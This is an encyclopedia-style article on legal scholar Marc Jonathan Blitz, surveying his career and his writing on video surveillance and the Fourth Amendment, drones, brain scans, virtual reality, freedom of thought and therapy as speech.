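# Marc Jonathan Blitz: career and scholarship on speech, privacy and technology

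## Training, law practice and academic posts

Marc Jonathan Blitz is an American legal scholar at Oklahoma City University School of Law. He writes about free speech and privacy, mostly about how new technologies affect them. His author biography at PYMNTS, a payments industry news site, lists his topics as public video surveillance, biometric identification, drones, the monitoring of internet activity, virtual and augmented reality, and deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images, made or altered with machine learning, that show something that did not happen. Most of the legal questions he asks about these technologies concern the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures by government.

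Blitz earned a B.A. from Harvard in 1989. In 2001 he received a J.D., the standard American law degree, and a Ph.D. in political science, both from the University of Chicago. The dates come from the author's note to his 2018 Oklahoma Law Review article, *Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News*.

He practiced law in Washington, D.C., at the firm Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr. According to *About Marc J. Blitz*, an undated profile on the academic paper host bepress, his work there covered telecommunications, privacy, computer law, intellectual property, constitutional law and anti-terrorism security measures. Outside the firm, he took on a project about police cameras on city streets, which also involved privacy and anti-terrorism measures.

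### The Constitution Project and its camera guidelines

While working in Washington, Blitz was one of the reporters for the Constitution Project's Liberty and Security Initiative. Such reporters are lawyers or academics who research and draft a text for a committee to debate and approve. The project's later *Guidelines for the Use of Body-Worn Cameras by Law Enforcement* (2016) describes the organization as a sponsor of independent, bipartisan committees that produce consensus reports on constitutional issues.

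Blitz helped to draft The Constitution Project's *Guidelines for Public Video Surveillance* (2006), a 60-page guide for the state and local officials who authorize, design and manage camera systems. Because he was one of several drafters and a committee had to agree on the text, the guide is weak evidence of his personal views. It does show the kind of problem he was working on before he published most of his academic writing.

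Few laws limited the use of cameras in public places. Cole and Whitehead (2007) described this gap in the newspaper Legal Times. David Cole, a Georgetown law professor, co-chaired the committee that issued the guidelines, and John Whitehead ran the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group in Virginia. They wrote that courts had not yet recognized that a pervasive system of public cameras infringes Fourth Amendment rights, or found that it unconstitutionally discourages speech, and that federal statutes offered little protection.

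Cole and Whitehead explained that the law had developed when cameras were less powerful. Until recently, people could remain anonymous on a crowded street even if a camera was filming. By 2007, cameras could magnify an image up to 400 times, follow a moving object and pick out particular faces, and a city could log each person's movements in a digital file. Cole and Whitehead thought that most law-abiding people expect some anonymity when they walk into a fertility clinic or an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, even though the sidewalk outside is public. They also worried that people might decide not to meet a controversial group or voice an unpopular opinion because a camera was running.

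Under the guidelines, cities would adopt limits that the courts had not imposed. As Cole and Whitehead present them, a city should adopt a permanent system only through an open and publicly accountable process. Elected officials should help design and approve it, so that a police department cannot develop it in secret. Written rules, codified in law, should govern when officers may watch people and how they may review and keep the footage. The city should limit access to the footage, keep detailed records of its use and audit those records periodically. Police should also use digital masking to remove the identifying features of people in stored footage who have nothing to do with an investigation. Some traffic-camera systems already blurred passengers' faces in this way.

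Cole and Whitehead wanted cities to ask first whether cameras work. They cited a British Home Office study that found cameras had no effect on violent crime, even though they took up nearly three-quarters of the office's spending on crime prevention. They acknowledged that cameras may help investigate crimes and may deter minor property crime.

One weakness of guidelines is that nobody has to follow them. At a public workshop held by the US Department of Homeland Security in December 2007, Christopher Slobogin, then a law professor at the University of Florida, said that 70 percent of the jurisdictions with cameras had no policy on them, and that existing policies usually carried no penalty (DHS Privacy Office, *Panel on Legal and Policy Perspectives*, 2007). He had asked the police chief of Clovis, a city with its own camera rules, and learned that nobody had ever been sanctioned under them.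 A violation of the Fourth Amendment, by contrast, can lead to damages, a court order, or the exclusion of evidence from a trial.

The guidelines were still put to some practical use. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, described the policy of Fresno, which had worked with both her group and the Constitution Project. Fresno's camera operators could watch a general area freely, but they needed reasonable suspicion to zoom in on one person and follow that person down the street. Police officers must meet the same standard before they stop and frisk someone. Mulligan's account does not separate the guidelines' influence from her own group's.

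Blitz sat on the same panel, where another speaker had said that much of the argument for cameras rests on how people perceive them, whether or not the cameras do anything. Blitz replied that what matters is "educated public perception". He meant a thorough conversation in which citizens make up their own minds, rather than researchers telling them what to think. Citizens would first consider the likely consequences of a permanent system, including some that few would think of in advance. He pointed to two that the same speaker had mentioned: litigators had begun to subpoena electronic toll pass records, and police departments could face freedom-of-information requests for their footage. His argument is close to the guidelines' own case for an open process of adoption.

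### Oklahoma City University

By the time of that workshop, Blitz was teaching constitutional law and national security law at Oklahoma City University. His bepress profile lists his courses as Legal Analysis, Administrative Law, National Security Law, and the Law of Alternative Dispute Resolution, which covers settling disputes outside court, such as through mediation. The law school's Merit Scholars voted him Professor of the Year in 2007. That same year, he used a Priddy fellowship to explore art and technology in teaching. He often commented on television and radio about constitutional law, privacy and national security.

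From 2006, Blitz and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, which has its base in Oklahoma City, together put on symposia and similar events about the law that governs counterterrorism. The city was the site of the April 1995 truck bombing that destroyed much of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building and killed 168 people.

The law school later set up a center of its own, the Alfred P. Murrah Center for Homeland Security Law and Policy, and dedicated it in April 2015, twenty years after the bombing. Oklahoma City University School of Law reported in its magazine that year that the director was Josh Snavely, an assistant dean. Blitz became director in 2016. In the magazine's 2016 issue, the school described the center's work as research and education on the legal challenges that legislators, policymakers and private companies face in dealing with terrorism and other threats.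 It also listed the second annual national summit on homeland security law, which covered cyber issues.

The same 2016 issue lists Blitz as the Alan Joseph Bennett Professor of Law, a title he still used in his 2018 article. Oklahoma City University School of Law's *2024 8th and Harvey Magazine* (2024) lists him only as "Professor of Law" and doesn't mention the directorship, though the same page gives a colleague's named chair in full. He may have given up both positions, or someone may just have shortened the entry. He was still on the faculty in 2024, and the magazine lists his recent chapters on the right to freedom of thought, on robots and the First Amendment, and, with Woodrow Barfield, on brain implants that enhance memory.

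### What the two amendments forbid

Both amendments restrain the government and mostly don't apply to private parties. A shopkeeper who films customers does not violate the Fourth Amendment, but the amendment does apply if the police use the shop's cameras as their own. Slobogin told the DHS Privacy Office workshop that it also covers police who act through private agents.

Much of the argument over the Fourth Amendment is about the meaning of the word "search". In ordinary English, a police officer who looks closely at a crowd is searching it. The Supreme Court uses a narrower definition. Under *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about a bugged public phone booth, the government conducts a search when it infringes an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. If no such expectation exists, the police need no justification under the amendment to look.

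The police traditionally need a warrant, which is a judge's permission based on probable cause, to conduct a search. Courts relax this requirement for lesser intrusions. The police can stop and frisk a person on the street if they have reasonable suspicion, which demands less certainty than probable cause. At a sobriety checkpoint, they need no suspicion of any particular driver, because the Supreme Court has accepted that drunk driving is a serious enough problem to justify briefly stopping everyone.

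A mobile phone company's records, for example, can show where a customer has been, day after day. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police need a warrant to obtain this information because it can be used to reconstruct all of a person's physical movements (ICNL, 2023).

Blitz added to the workshop's summary of the law that cameras inside a home or business are treated more strictly than cameras on a street. Federal courts treat hidden police cameras in private places as a search and impose conditions modeled on the Wiretap Act, the federal statute on intercepting conversations. In a 1984 case, he explained, a federal appeals court required the police to show that normal methods had failed or were not worth trying. The police also had to describe the conduct they wanted to film, stop filming once they no longer needed to, and capture as little else as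 possible. Blitz was interested that the judges had borrowed these conditions from Congress. He thought the law on public cameras might develop in the same way, with courts looking to statutes to decide what the Constitution requires.

First Amendment cases, by contrast, begin with coverage, which is whether an act counts as speech under the amendment at all. A man who parks his car across his neighbor's driveway may be trying to tell the neighbor something, but a parking fine raises no serious free speech question. If he were fined for a bumper sticker that insults the mayor, the fine would immediately raise a free speech question, because the sticker is speech. Coverage is often easy to settle for words and pictures, but much harder for some of the things Blitz writes about, such as what a person does inside a virtual world.

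Protection is a separate matter of how strongly the First Amendment shields an act from regulation. Some expression gets no protection, even though it consists entirely of words. In his 2018 article, Blitz gives the example of selling fake concert tickets. The seller communicates with the buyer, but prosecutors can still charge him because fraud is one of a few categories of expression that courts have historically left unprotected. Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, is another. Blitz reads the Supreme Court's decisions as protecting a lie about a matter of public concern unless it falls into one of these categories.

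Government can restrict even protected speech, but courts test the laws that do so, and the choice of test often decides the case. The hardest test to pass is strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts generally apply it when a law singles out speech because of its content. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) involved a small Arizona church that put up temporary signs to tell people where its Sunday services would be. The town allowed such signs no more than 12 hours before a service and required their removal within an hour after it, while political signs could be larger and stay up far longer. The town defended the rules by citing traffic safety and the look of the streets. The Supreme Court struck them down because a sign giving directions to a church is no more distracting or unsightly than a campaign sign of the same size.

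Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding than strict scrutiny and typically applies to rules that don't depend on the speaker's message. The law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City had responded to noise complaints about concerts at a Central Park bandshell by requiring every performer there to use the city's sound equipment and technician, whatever the music or the cause. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the city had a real interest in limiting the noise and did not have to prove, as strict scrutiny would have required, that no less restrictive rule would have worked.

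## Privacy in public places and in the mind

The expectation-of-privacy test from *Katz* comes from a concurring opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. The person must have actually expected privacy, and society must regard that expectation as reasonable. Someone who shuts the door of a phone booth before making a call meets both conditions. A woman walking down a busy street may hope that nobody will notice where she goes, but her expectation does not count as reasonable, because she can't order everyone around her to look away.

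In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a car that police had tracked with a radio transmitter. It held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. Several federal appeals courts later held, on similar grounds, that GPS tracking on public roads was not a search. This rule was easy to apply and let police do their job of watching the streets. It also let a city record everyone who used its streets, keep the footage and review it later, without having to justify any of this under the Fourth Amendment.

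In *Video Surveillance and the Constitution of Public Space* (2004), a 133-page article in the Texas Law Review, Blitz asked how to fit the Fourth Amendment to what his subtitle calls "a World That Tracks Image and Identity". He compared the mass recording of law-abiding people to unrestricted house-to-house searches, which the amendment clearly forbids. He also argued that an archive of footage lets officials, in effect, stop people at random and look them over closely. One of his illustrations was "Private Eye", a science fiction story by Lewis Padgett in which the authorities can replay what a person did years ago. Blitz returned to several of the 2004 article's arguments in *The Fourth Amendment Future of Public Surveillance* (2013), published in the American University Law Review.

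### Recording as the dividing line

The 2013 article was a response to *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police in Washington suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of drug trafficking and attached a GPS device to his car after their warrant had expired. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the police had physically intruded on private property. Five justices, in separate opinions, thought that long-term tracking could be a search even without a trespass, but they did not settle how long the tracking would have to last.

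The appeals court in the same case had tried to explain why the length of tracking matters. An observer learns little about a woman from one visit to a gynecologist but a good deal more if she visits a baby supply store a few weeks later, and a month of such details adds up to a "mosaic" of her life. Blitz doubted that judges could apply this idea consistently. The appeals court had ruled that 28 days of tracking was a search, while another court found no search when police tracked a man for 60 hours and 1,650 miles. Yet a woman could easily visit both the doctor and the store within 60 hours.

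Blitz also thought that the expectation-of-privacy test gave judges little help in drawing a line. A government could lower people's expectations just by announcing that it would track them. Expectations also change with technology, and Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher found that the Court's view of them often differs from the public's.

His alternative depends on the technology police use, not on how much they learn. Under his rule, police conduct a search when they record people or events outside the recording officer's presence. They can also conduct one by magnifying details of a person, or of something the person is carrying, that they could otherwise discover only with a pat-down or by going through the person's belongings. Whether they record for "two minutes or two weeks" makes no difference.

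Blitz draws the line at recording, though he accepts that footage nobody watches reveals nothing. He argues that the Fourth Amendment does not protect privacy in general and is mainly meant to prevent "fishing expeditions", in which officials go through the lives of people they have no reason to suspect, hoping to find something. Airport screeners, for example, may check every bag for weapons, but they may not use the checkpoint to look for evidence of crime in general. Stored footage makes the same kind of search possible on a street, because police can pause it, replay it, compare it with footage from another day and notice things that a bystander would have missed.

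The part of the rule about magnification builds on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Police in a car on a public street had pointed a thermal imager at a house to find out whether someone inside was growing marijuana under heat lamps. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because, without the imager, the police would have had to enter the house to get the information. Blitz would apply the same reasoning to a camera that reads the letter in someone's hand. In 2011, at least 1,250 of Chicago's cameras could already zoom in far enough to read the text of a book. He would also protect a mobile phone call on the street from police microphones, since in 1967 the caller would have used a phone booth.

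Under *Knotts*, police who use a city's cameras to follow a woman for a month have probably not conducted a Fourth Amendment search. Under the separate opinions in *Jones*, they probably have, but nobody can say on which day it began. Under Blitz's rule, the search began when an operator first recorded her. The police would have to show that it was reasonable, and they would probably need a warrant because they had targeted her.

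Suppose the cameras record everyone all the time, and a detective decides at the end of the month to trace her route. The general recording is still a search, but Blitz suggests courts could give police more leeway over it. To trace her in the archive, the detective would have to meet the same requirements as to target her from the start. If the operator had only watched her live, without recording or magnifying anything, there would generally be no search.

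### Objections to the rule

One worry is that the rule would seriously hinder investigations. Police identified suspects in the 2005 London bombings and the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing from footage whose value became clear only after the attacks, so nobody could have applied for a warrant in advance. Blitz replies that a search is unconstitutional only if it is unreasonable. Courts already allow roadblocks, and drug tests in some schools and workplaces, without suspicion of any particular person, provided that other safeguards limit what officials can do. The conditions listed in his 2004 article were standardized procedures, little intrusion and a clear need created by a serious security risk.

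He acknowledges that these safeguards have typically applied outside criminal investigations, and he does not work out how they would apply to street cameras. This is a large gap because most city cameras record continuously, so in practice the safeguards would determine what police may do with them.

Slobogin would go much further than Blitz. In a model statute, he defined a search as any government effort to find evidence of unlawful conduct, even if an officer only watches someone walk down the street. Blitz grants that this is closer to what "search" means in ordinary English. It also removes the temptation for police to switch to methods the courts haven't considered yet. But he thinks that, as a constitutional rule, it would cover virtually everything police look at, because their job is to look for crime.

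Body cameras are a harder case for the rule. Blitz excludes them, along with dashboard cameras, because they record an officer's own encounters and not events far away. He compares an officer's phone picture to a modern form of note-taking. However, he makes an exception for a hypothetical fleet of police cars with rotating cameras that film and magnify everything around them. If police combined the footage into an ongoing record of citizens' movements, he would call that a search. A court would then have to decide how much footage police could combine before it became a search, which is close to the mosaic question he wanted to avoid. Facial recognition makes the question more pressing. Ferguson's *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* describes networked cameras that can identify every person who walks past.

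The law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron had proposed asking whether a technology can support broad and indiscriminate surveillance, a test that deals with pooled footage more directly. Blitz concedes this advantage but considers their test less predictable. He asks, for example, how a court should treat a system that blurs faces if police can easily remove the blurring. He returned to body cameras in a 2015 brief for the American Constitution Society, which Oklahoma City University School of Law lists as *Police-Worn Body Cameras: Evidentiary Benefits and Privacy Threats*.

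### Carpenter and Chatrie

Blitz's rule covers recording by the police, but much of the Boston footage came from businesses and bystanders. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. Blitz thought his rule could still apply to private recordings if the private party was acting as an agent of the state. Otherwise, he wrote, the Supreme Court might have to change the doctrine, and it would still need to explain why footage of public places deserves any protection.

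In *Carpenter*, the Court declined to apply the doctrine to a phone company's location records because they reveal much about a person's life and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. Police can also use the records to retrace anyone's past movements, including those of people who were not under suspicion when the company made the records. This is close to Blitz's worry about archives. But the Court based its decision on privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", which left room to argue that a few hours of data would not infringe that privacy. The majority also wrote that it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

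The argument about a few hours of data reached the Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019, a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data on the phones inside a given area at a given time. Google produced anonymous location data for phones within 150 meters of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. The police narrowed the list and received two hours of data on the remaining phones, then narrowed it again and obtained the identities of three people, including Okello Chatrie. A panel of the federal appeals court held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed only two hours of data to Google.

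The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, on June 29, 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, even over a short period. The government had argued that obtaining a small amount of data did not count as a search. The Court answered that it had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only once an intrusion "goes too far". In 2013, Blitz had made nearly the same point, citing the same page of *Kyllo* that the Court later cited.

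The Court did not adopt the rest of his rule. It kept the expectation-of-privacy test and treated the police's acquisition of the data as the search, whereas Blitz would treat the recording as the search. Phone data also tracks people into homes and doctors' offices, which a street camera cannot do. *Chatrie* therefore supports Blitz on duration but leaves his main example, the police camera on a public street, undecided. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that *Jones* and *Carpenter* should lead courts to treat AI-assisted camera networks as a search, but accepts that earlier decisions had not settled the question.

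Chatrie may still lose his case. The justices sent it back to the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

### Drones and the right to record

The First Amendment may protect recording by private people. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers at work. Seth Kreimer, a law professor whom Blitz cites, compares recorded images to the sketches in a diary. A reporter who flies a camera over a protest can make a similar claim. Police who fly the same model over the protest cannot rely on the reporter's free speech argument, and the protesters may have a Fourth Amendment complaint.

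Blitz, Grimsley and colleagues (2015) considered both sides of this problem in *Regulating Drones Under the First and Fourth Amendments*, published in the William and Mary Law Review. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to integrate drones into the national airspace by September 2015. The authors argued that the agency may burden speech-related flights if the restriction is evenhanded and would reasonably promote safe flying, but that it would probably need further action from Congress to restrict flights to protect privacy. On this view, the agency could set a height limit for all drones near an airport, but would probably need new authority to stop people from filming their neighbors' gardens.

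Blitz and his co-authors also expected the law and customs of private flight to influence the limits on government drones. There is precedent in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), where the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a back yard from an airplane because any member of the public flying over could have seen the same thing. By that logic, police might gain more freedom to use drones as private drones became common. In 2013, Blitz had called it paradoxical that police drones should face less oversight just because private citizens could buy them. The joint article predicts how the law will develop, so it doesn't strictly contradict him. Under his own rule, though, remote recording by police would be a search no matter how many hobbyists owned drones.

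### Brain scans

Blitz worried that street cameras could capture hints of people's private thoughts, such as an anxious face outside a doctor's office. Brain scans raise the same concern more directly. *Searching Minds by Scanning Brains* (Blitz, 2017) examines how the Constitution might limit the government's use of these scans.

Much depends on whether a scan is more like a blood test or testimony. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody may be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), police had a doctor draw blood from a suspected drunk driver against his will. The Supreme Court found no Fifth Amendment violation, because blood is physical evidence and the man had not been forced to communicate anything.

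A brain scan also measures something physical, such as blood flow. But police would want it for what it might reveal about the suspect's beliefs or memories, which they would otherwise have to ask about. The Court noticed a similar difficulty in *Schmerber*, remarking that a lie detector measures changes in the body but may be used to obtain what is essentially testimony.

Blitz considers the Fourth Amendment as well as the Fifth. He gives self-incrimination one chapter and searches another, titled "The Fourth (and First) Amendment". Even if a court treated a scan like a blood test, the Fourth Amendment could still apply, because the Court in *Schmerber* treated the blood draw as a search. His reasoning about magnification also supports applying the Fourth Amendment. A scan that revealed a memory might tell police what they could otherwise learn only by reading a diary, and they would need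 to justify it even if nobody touched the suspect.

The choice of amendment matters because police with probable cause can get a warrant to read a diary, but no warrant lets them force a suspect to testify against himself. Someone who relied only on the Fourth Amendment might therefore have to submit to a scan if a judge approved it. By bringing in the First Amendment, Blitz connects the problem to freedom of thought, a subject of his other work.

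## Virtual reality and freedom of thought

Freedom of thought is a person's right to form beliefs and direct their own mental life without government control. American courts have rarely had to define it, because governments could not reach thoughts that people kept to themselves. But people also think with the help of books, films and computer simulations, and a government can restrict those. In much of his work on the First Amendment, Blitz asks whether it protects only messages that pass between people, or also a person's freedom to shape their own experience and thinking.

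Blitz often uses the case of *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Georgia had convicted Robert Eli Stanley of possessing an obscene film in his own home. The state could have prosecuted a shop for selling the film, but the Supreme Court ruled that it could not punish Stanley just for having it. The Court wrote that government may not base a law on the desire to control a person's private thoughts. Later decisions kept the ruling narrow, holding, for example, that people have no right to watch obscene films in a public theater or to bring them home from elsewhere.

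Blitz applied this idea to virtual reality in *The Freedom of 3D Thought* (2008), published in the Cardozo Law Review. He gave a qualified defense of the view that government must let people spend time in virtual worlds, however unwise that may be. Part of the argument, which he restated a year later, concerns solitary activities. The Supreme Court doesn't require a private pastime to have artistic merit before the First Amendment covers it. It doesn't always require a message either, since it protects abstract art. Blitz therefore sees no convincing reason to exclude other harmless ones, such as exploring a simulated landscape. But he worried that users might confuse an illusion with the real world, or come to see terrible violence as normal.

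### Worlds without a story

Second Life is an online world in which users control a character, called an avatar, but have no mission to complete. They can build things, chat, or float over a city. Blitz's *A First Amendment for Second Life* (2009) argues that the First Amendment should cover all of these activities.

In the early 1980s, courts treated arcade games as no more expressive than chess or baseball. That began to change in 2001, when a federal appeals court ruled against an Indianapolis ordinance that kept unaccompanied minors away from violent arcade games. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that most of the games were stories, with themes as old as literature. Other courts followed him, but one suggested in 2002 that "digitized pinball machines" would still get no protection. By that logic, a virtual experience without a plot, such as floating over a city in Second Life, may not count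 as speech even though a zombie game with a plot does.

Blitz thinks these courts protected games for the wrong reason. The Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, which have no clear message. Some experimental films consist only of moving shapes. In the Nintendo game Electroplankton, players make music by interacting with animated plankton and have no points to score. Blitz argues that if a film of those plankton would be speech, the game is speech too.

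Blitz's second premise is that pictures and sounds on a screen can stir people's feelings but don't usually injure anyone or take their money, so government has little justification for regulating them. He concludes from the two premises that creative activity with images or sound should be presumed to be speech unless it is mixed with something that threatens people or property. He accepts that mechanical pinball, chess and solitaire would then be speech too, and thinks courts were wrong to exclude them.

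The law professor Kevin Saunders objects that someone playing a game isn't communicating with anybody. The designer may communicate with the player, but the player only gives instructions to a machine. Even in a game with other people, Saunders says, a batter who hits the ball to the shortstop is not telling him to throw it to first base. Saunders would protect virtual worlds because people talk to each other there.

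Blitz replies that people often have to instruct a machine in order to create or enjoy expression. A pianist presses keys, and the artist Myron Krueger built a room with floor sensors that visitors could play like an instrument by walking around. Players can also record what happens on their screens. Blitz argues that it would be strange to protect the recording but not the play that produced the same images.

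These replies work well for Electroplankton but less well for chess, because most players care little about how the pieces look. Blitz's argument for chess therefore depends almost entirely on its harmlessness. But sorting a sock drawer is also harmless, and few people would call it speech. Blitz considers Daniel Wachtell's proposal to protect all harmless action, and finds it more convincing for private rooms and electronic spaces than for public life. Even if the proposal applied only in those spaces, "speech" would come close to meaning liberty in general.

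Two years later, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It pointed to the games' characters, dialogue and plots, as well as the player's interaction with the virtual world. The result fits Blitz's view, but the Court did not settle whether the First Amendment protects a game with no story.

Virtual worlds can also cause real harm. Second Life users could exchange real money for its currency, the Linden dollar, and spy shops there sold devices for listening in on other people's conversations. Some scholars would separate the practical parts of a virtual world from the artistic parts and regulate only the practical ones. Blitz would instead ask what harm the state is trying to prevent. A virtual statue in a plaza harms nobody, but if its owner hides a listening device in it, the state may have good reason to step in, even if the statue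 is still art. The same goes for acts that abuse other people's money or reputation. Blitz expects such rules would often have to pass a form of intermediate scrutiny.

Some scholars wanted the First Amendment to bind the companies that run virtual worlds, as it binds a company that owns and governs a town. Blitz disagreed, partly because users can leave a virtual world and protest elsewhere. He also pointed out that such a rule would prevent players from joining a designer in creating an online theocracy, because would-be dissenters would have First Amendment rights against it.

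### Choosing to believe an illusion

In *The Right to an Artificial Reality?* (2021), an essay in the Michigan Technology Law Review, Blitz asks whether people may use technology to weaken their own sense of what is real. He draws mainly on the science fiction of Philip K. Dick, but starts with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "Experience Machine". A person lies in a tank while electrodes feed experiences into their brain, such as climbing a mountain or talking with a friend. Unlike Second Life users, who know that they are looking at a screen, this person believes that the experiences are really happening. Nozick thought that a life in the machine would be a poor one, and Blitz asks whether the government could stop someone who wanted it anyway.

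The simplest argument for a right to use the machine is that dreams deceive people too, and government could not constitutionally restrict dreaming. But people usually recognize a dream once they wake up, and they don't build careers or friendships in it. In Dick's story "We Can Remember It for You Wholesale", Douglas Quail can't afford a trip to Mars, so he pays a company to implant the memory of one. The company also erases his memory of visiting its office and offers him fake souvenirs. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin compares speech to a workshop, where people can try out an idea before they commit to it. Quail wants to commit himself to a false past with no way of discovering that it is false. Blitz suggests that this may be more like psychosurgery than reading a novel.

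Blitz nonetheless gives two reasons not to exclude such technology from First Amendment protection altogether. Nozick assumed that people could do the real thing instead, but some can't. In one of Dick's novels, colonists stuck on a bleak Mars take a drug that makes them feel they are living in a town on Earth. In 1964, the writer Stanislaw Lem imagined that simulations could restore the experience of movement to paralyzed and bedridden people.

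His other reason is that the brain already shapes much of what people perceive and remember. A woman may sincerely remember seeing a friend at a party that the friend never attended. Blitz asks whether people might have some right to shape such mistakes if they will happen anyway. This is the weaker reason, because an honest mistake does not justify deliberate self-deception. Blitz accepts this for witnesses, who have no right to erase or distort their memories of a crime just because memory is imperfect.

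Blitz argues that government can't restrict an artificial reality just because it thinks people should spend their time better, but that it has a stronger case when self-deception affects others. A man who feels guilty about mistreating his brother might implant a memory in which the brother deserved it, and Blitz asks whether he could then be liable for defamation. If many people shared an illusion, they might lose the common facts that democratic debate depends on. Someone who thinks a simulation is real is also at risk of manipulation, because they won't know that they can ask to pause it.

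Blitz tentatively concludes that some uses of an Experience Machine or of memory modification seem to fall "squarely within the realm of freedom of thought". In his view, a virtual world isn't automatically outside the First Amendment because it seems real, but government should have room to protect people when such a world crowds out their real lives instead of adding to them. Government might also make sure that people don't undercut their obligations to the justice system and to others. Where someone else controls a person's mental experience, First Amendment interests might even require the government to defend that person's autonomy, not just allow it to.

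Blitz's point about crowding out is hard to reconcile with his rejection of paternalism. Someone who spends every evening in a simulation may be neglecting his friends, but so may someone who reads novels every evening, and the government can't take away the novels. Perhaps the difference is that the reader knows he is reading and can stop. If so, requiring simulations to remind users where they are would address the problem more directly than limiting how long people can use them.

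### Enhancing the mind

Blitz's 2010 article *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind* discussed drugs and devices that could improve memory or concentration. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued that the mind can extend beyond the brain. On this view, if a woman relies on her phone to remember names and appointments, the phone may be as much a part of her memory as her neurons are.

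Blitz's *Freedom of Thought and the Structure of American Constitutional Rights* (2021) considers how courts might protect this kind of thinking. It is a chapter in *The Law and Ethics of Freedom of Thought*, which he edited with the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz. Many writers call freedom of thought an absolute right. Absolute protection makes sense against a government that wants to perform brain surgery on dissidents. But an absolute right to alter one's own mind would stop the government from regulating even very dangerous drugs, and Bublitz concludes that absolute protection can't extend that far.

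Blitz agrees, but he worries that if the right were all-or-nothing, courts would give people no protection whenever the government could point to a health risk. He proposes a right with a strongly protected core and a weaker periphery. The drug propranolol, for example, may dampen painful memories. If officials restricted it because of side effects, the restriction would probably fall in the periphery and might face something like intermediate scrutiny. They might have to require a doctor's supervision instead of banning the drug, if supervision would protect patients as well. If they banned it because they thought people ought to live with their painful memories, the ban could face scrutiny as strict as that applied at the core.

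Courts have said little about such a right, and that little isn't encouraging for Blitz. In *Doe v. City of Lafayette* (2004), a convicted sex offender argued that a city had banned him from its parks because of his thoughts about children there. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects "pure thought", but that the city was regulating his conduct in going to the parks. The same reasoning could apply to taking a drug, which is also conduct. Frederick Schauer, a leading First Amendment scholar, has doubted that there is an independent principle of freedom of thought, though he set aside technologies that might read or change thoughts directly.

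### Practicing violence

Blitz and Barfield (2018) edited *The Law of Virtual and Augmented Reality*, a collection on simulated worlds and on devices that add images to a person's view of real places. In one chapter, *Augmented and Virtual Reality, Freedom of Expression* (2018), Blitz discusses the personalization of public space. In another, *The First Amendment, Video Games, and Virtual Reality Training* (2018), he discusses training, which is a hard case for his theory.

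Suppose a man builds a virtual copy of a real school and rehearses a shooting in it. He is alone, and the simulation consists only of images and sound. The presumption from 2009 would initially treat the simulation as speech, but he is using it to practice for something he plans to do in the real world. Blitz would not remove protection just because the simulation has a practical use, so whether it stays protected depends on the threat of harm. If police found messages showing that he planned an attack, they could act on the plan, just as they could if he had drawn a map of the school.

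The case is harder if the person has no known plan. Saunders and other scholars have argued that states may restrict minors' access to violent games, and one concern is that the games train them in violence. Blitz answered in 2009 that a state would then have to restrict violent films and books too, or explain why games are different. With virtual reality, a state could point to a difference, because users can practice their aim and film viewers can't. In 2021, Blitz thought it conceivable that violence in an immersive simulation would get less protection than violence in a movie.

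His harm principle needs a further rule for when the state may intervene in such cases. If the state must wait until somebody is in immediate danger, it may act too late, but if it can act on any increase in a dangerous skill, it could ban an ordinary shooting game or a flight simulator. Considering the legislature's motive, which matters in his work on enhancement, would rule out a law meant to suppress violent fantasies, but not an overly broad law sincerely meant to prevent shootings.

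### When a therapist's talk is speech

Talk therapy uses conversation alone to change how people think. Blitz's *Free Speech, Occupational Speech, and Psychotherapy* (2016) argues that the First Amendment shields only part of it from the state. A client who is deciding whether to forgive her father is doing something close to writing in a diary, and Blitz wants First Amendment law to stop the state from forcing its values on her. But she may also rely on her therapist to notice that she is severely depressed and to suggest proper treatment. Government has long regulated that kind of help to protect people's health, and Blitz wants the law to allow this regulation.

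The Supreme Court took up a similar problem in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). A 2019 Colorado law barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. It allowed them to offer acceptance and support, and to help clients undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. The lower courts treated it as a regulation of professional conduct and applied the most lenient constitutional test.

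On March 31, 2026, the Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. It held that the law, as applied to her, discriminated based on viewpoint, and that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. It sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

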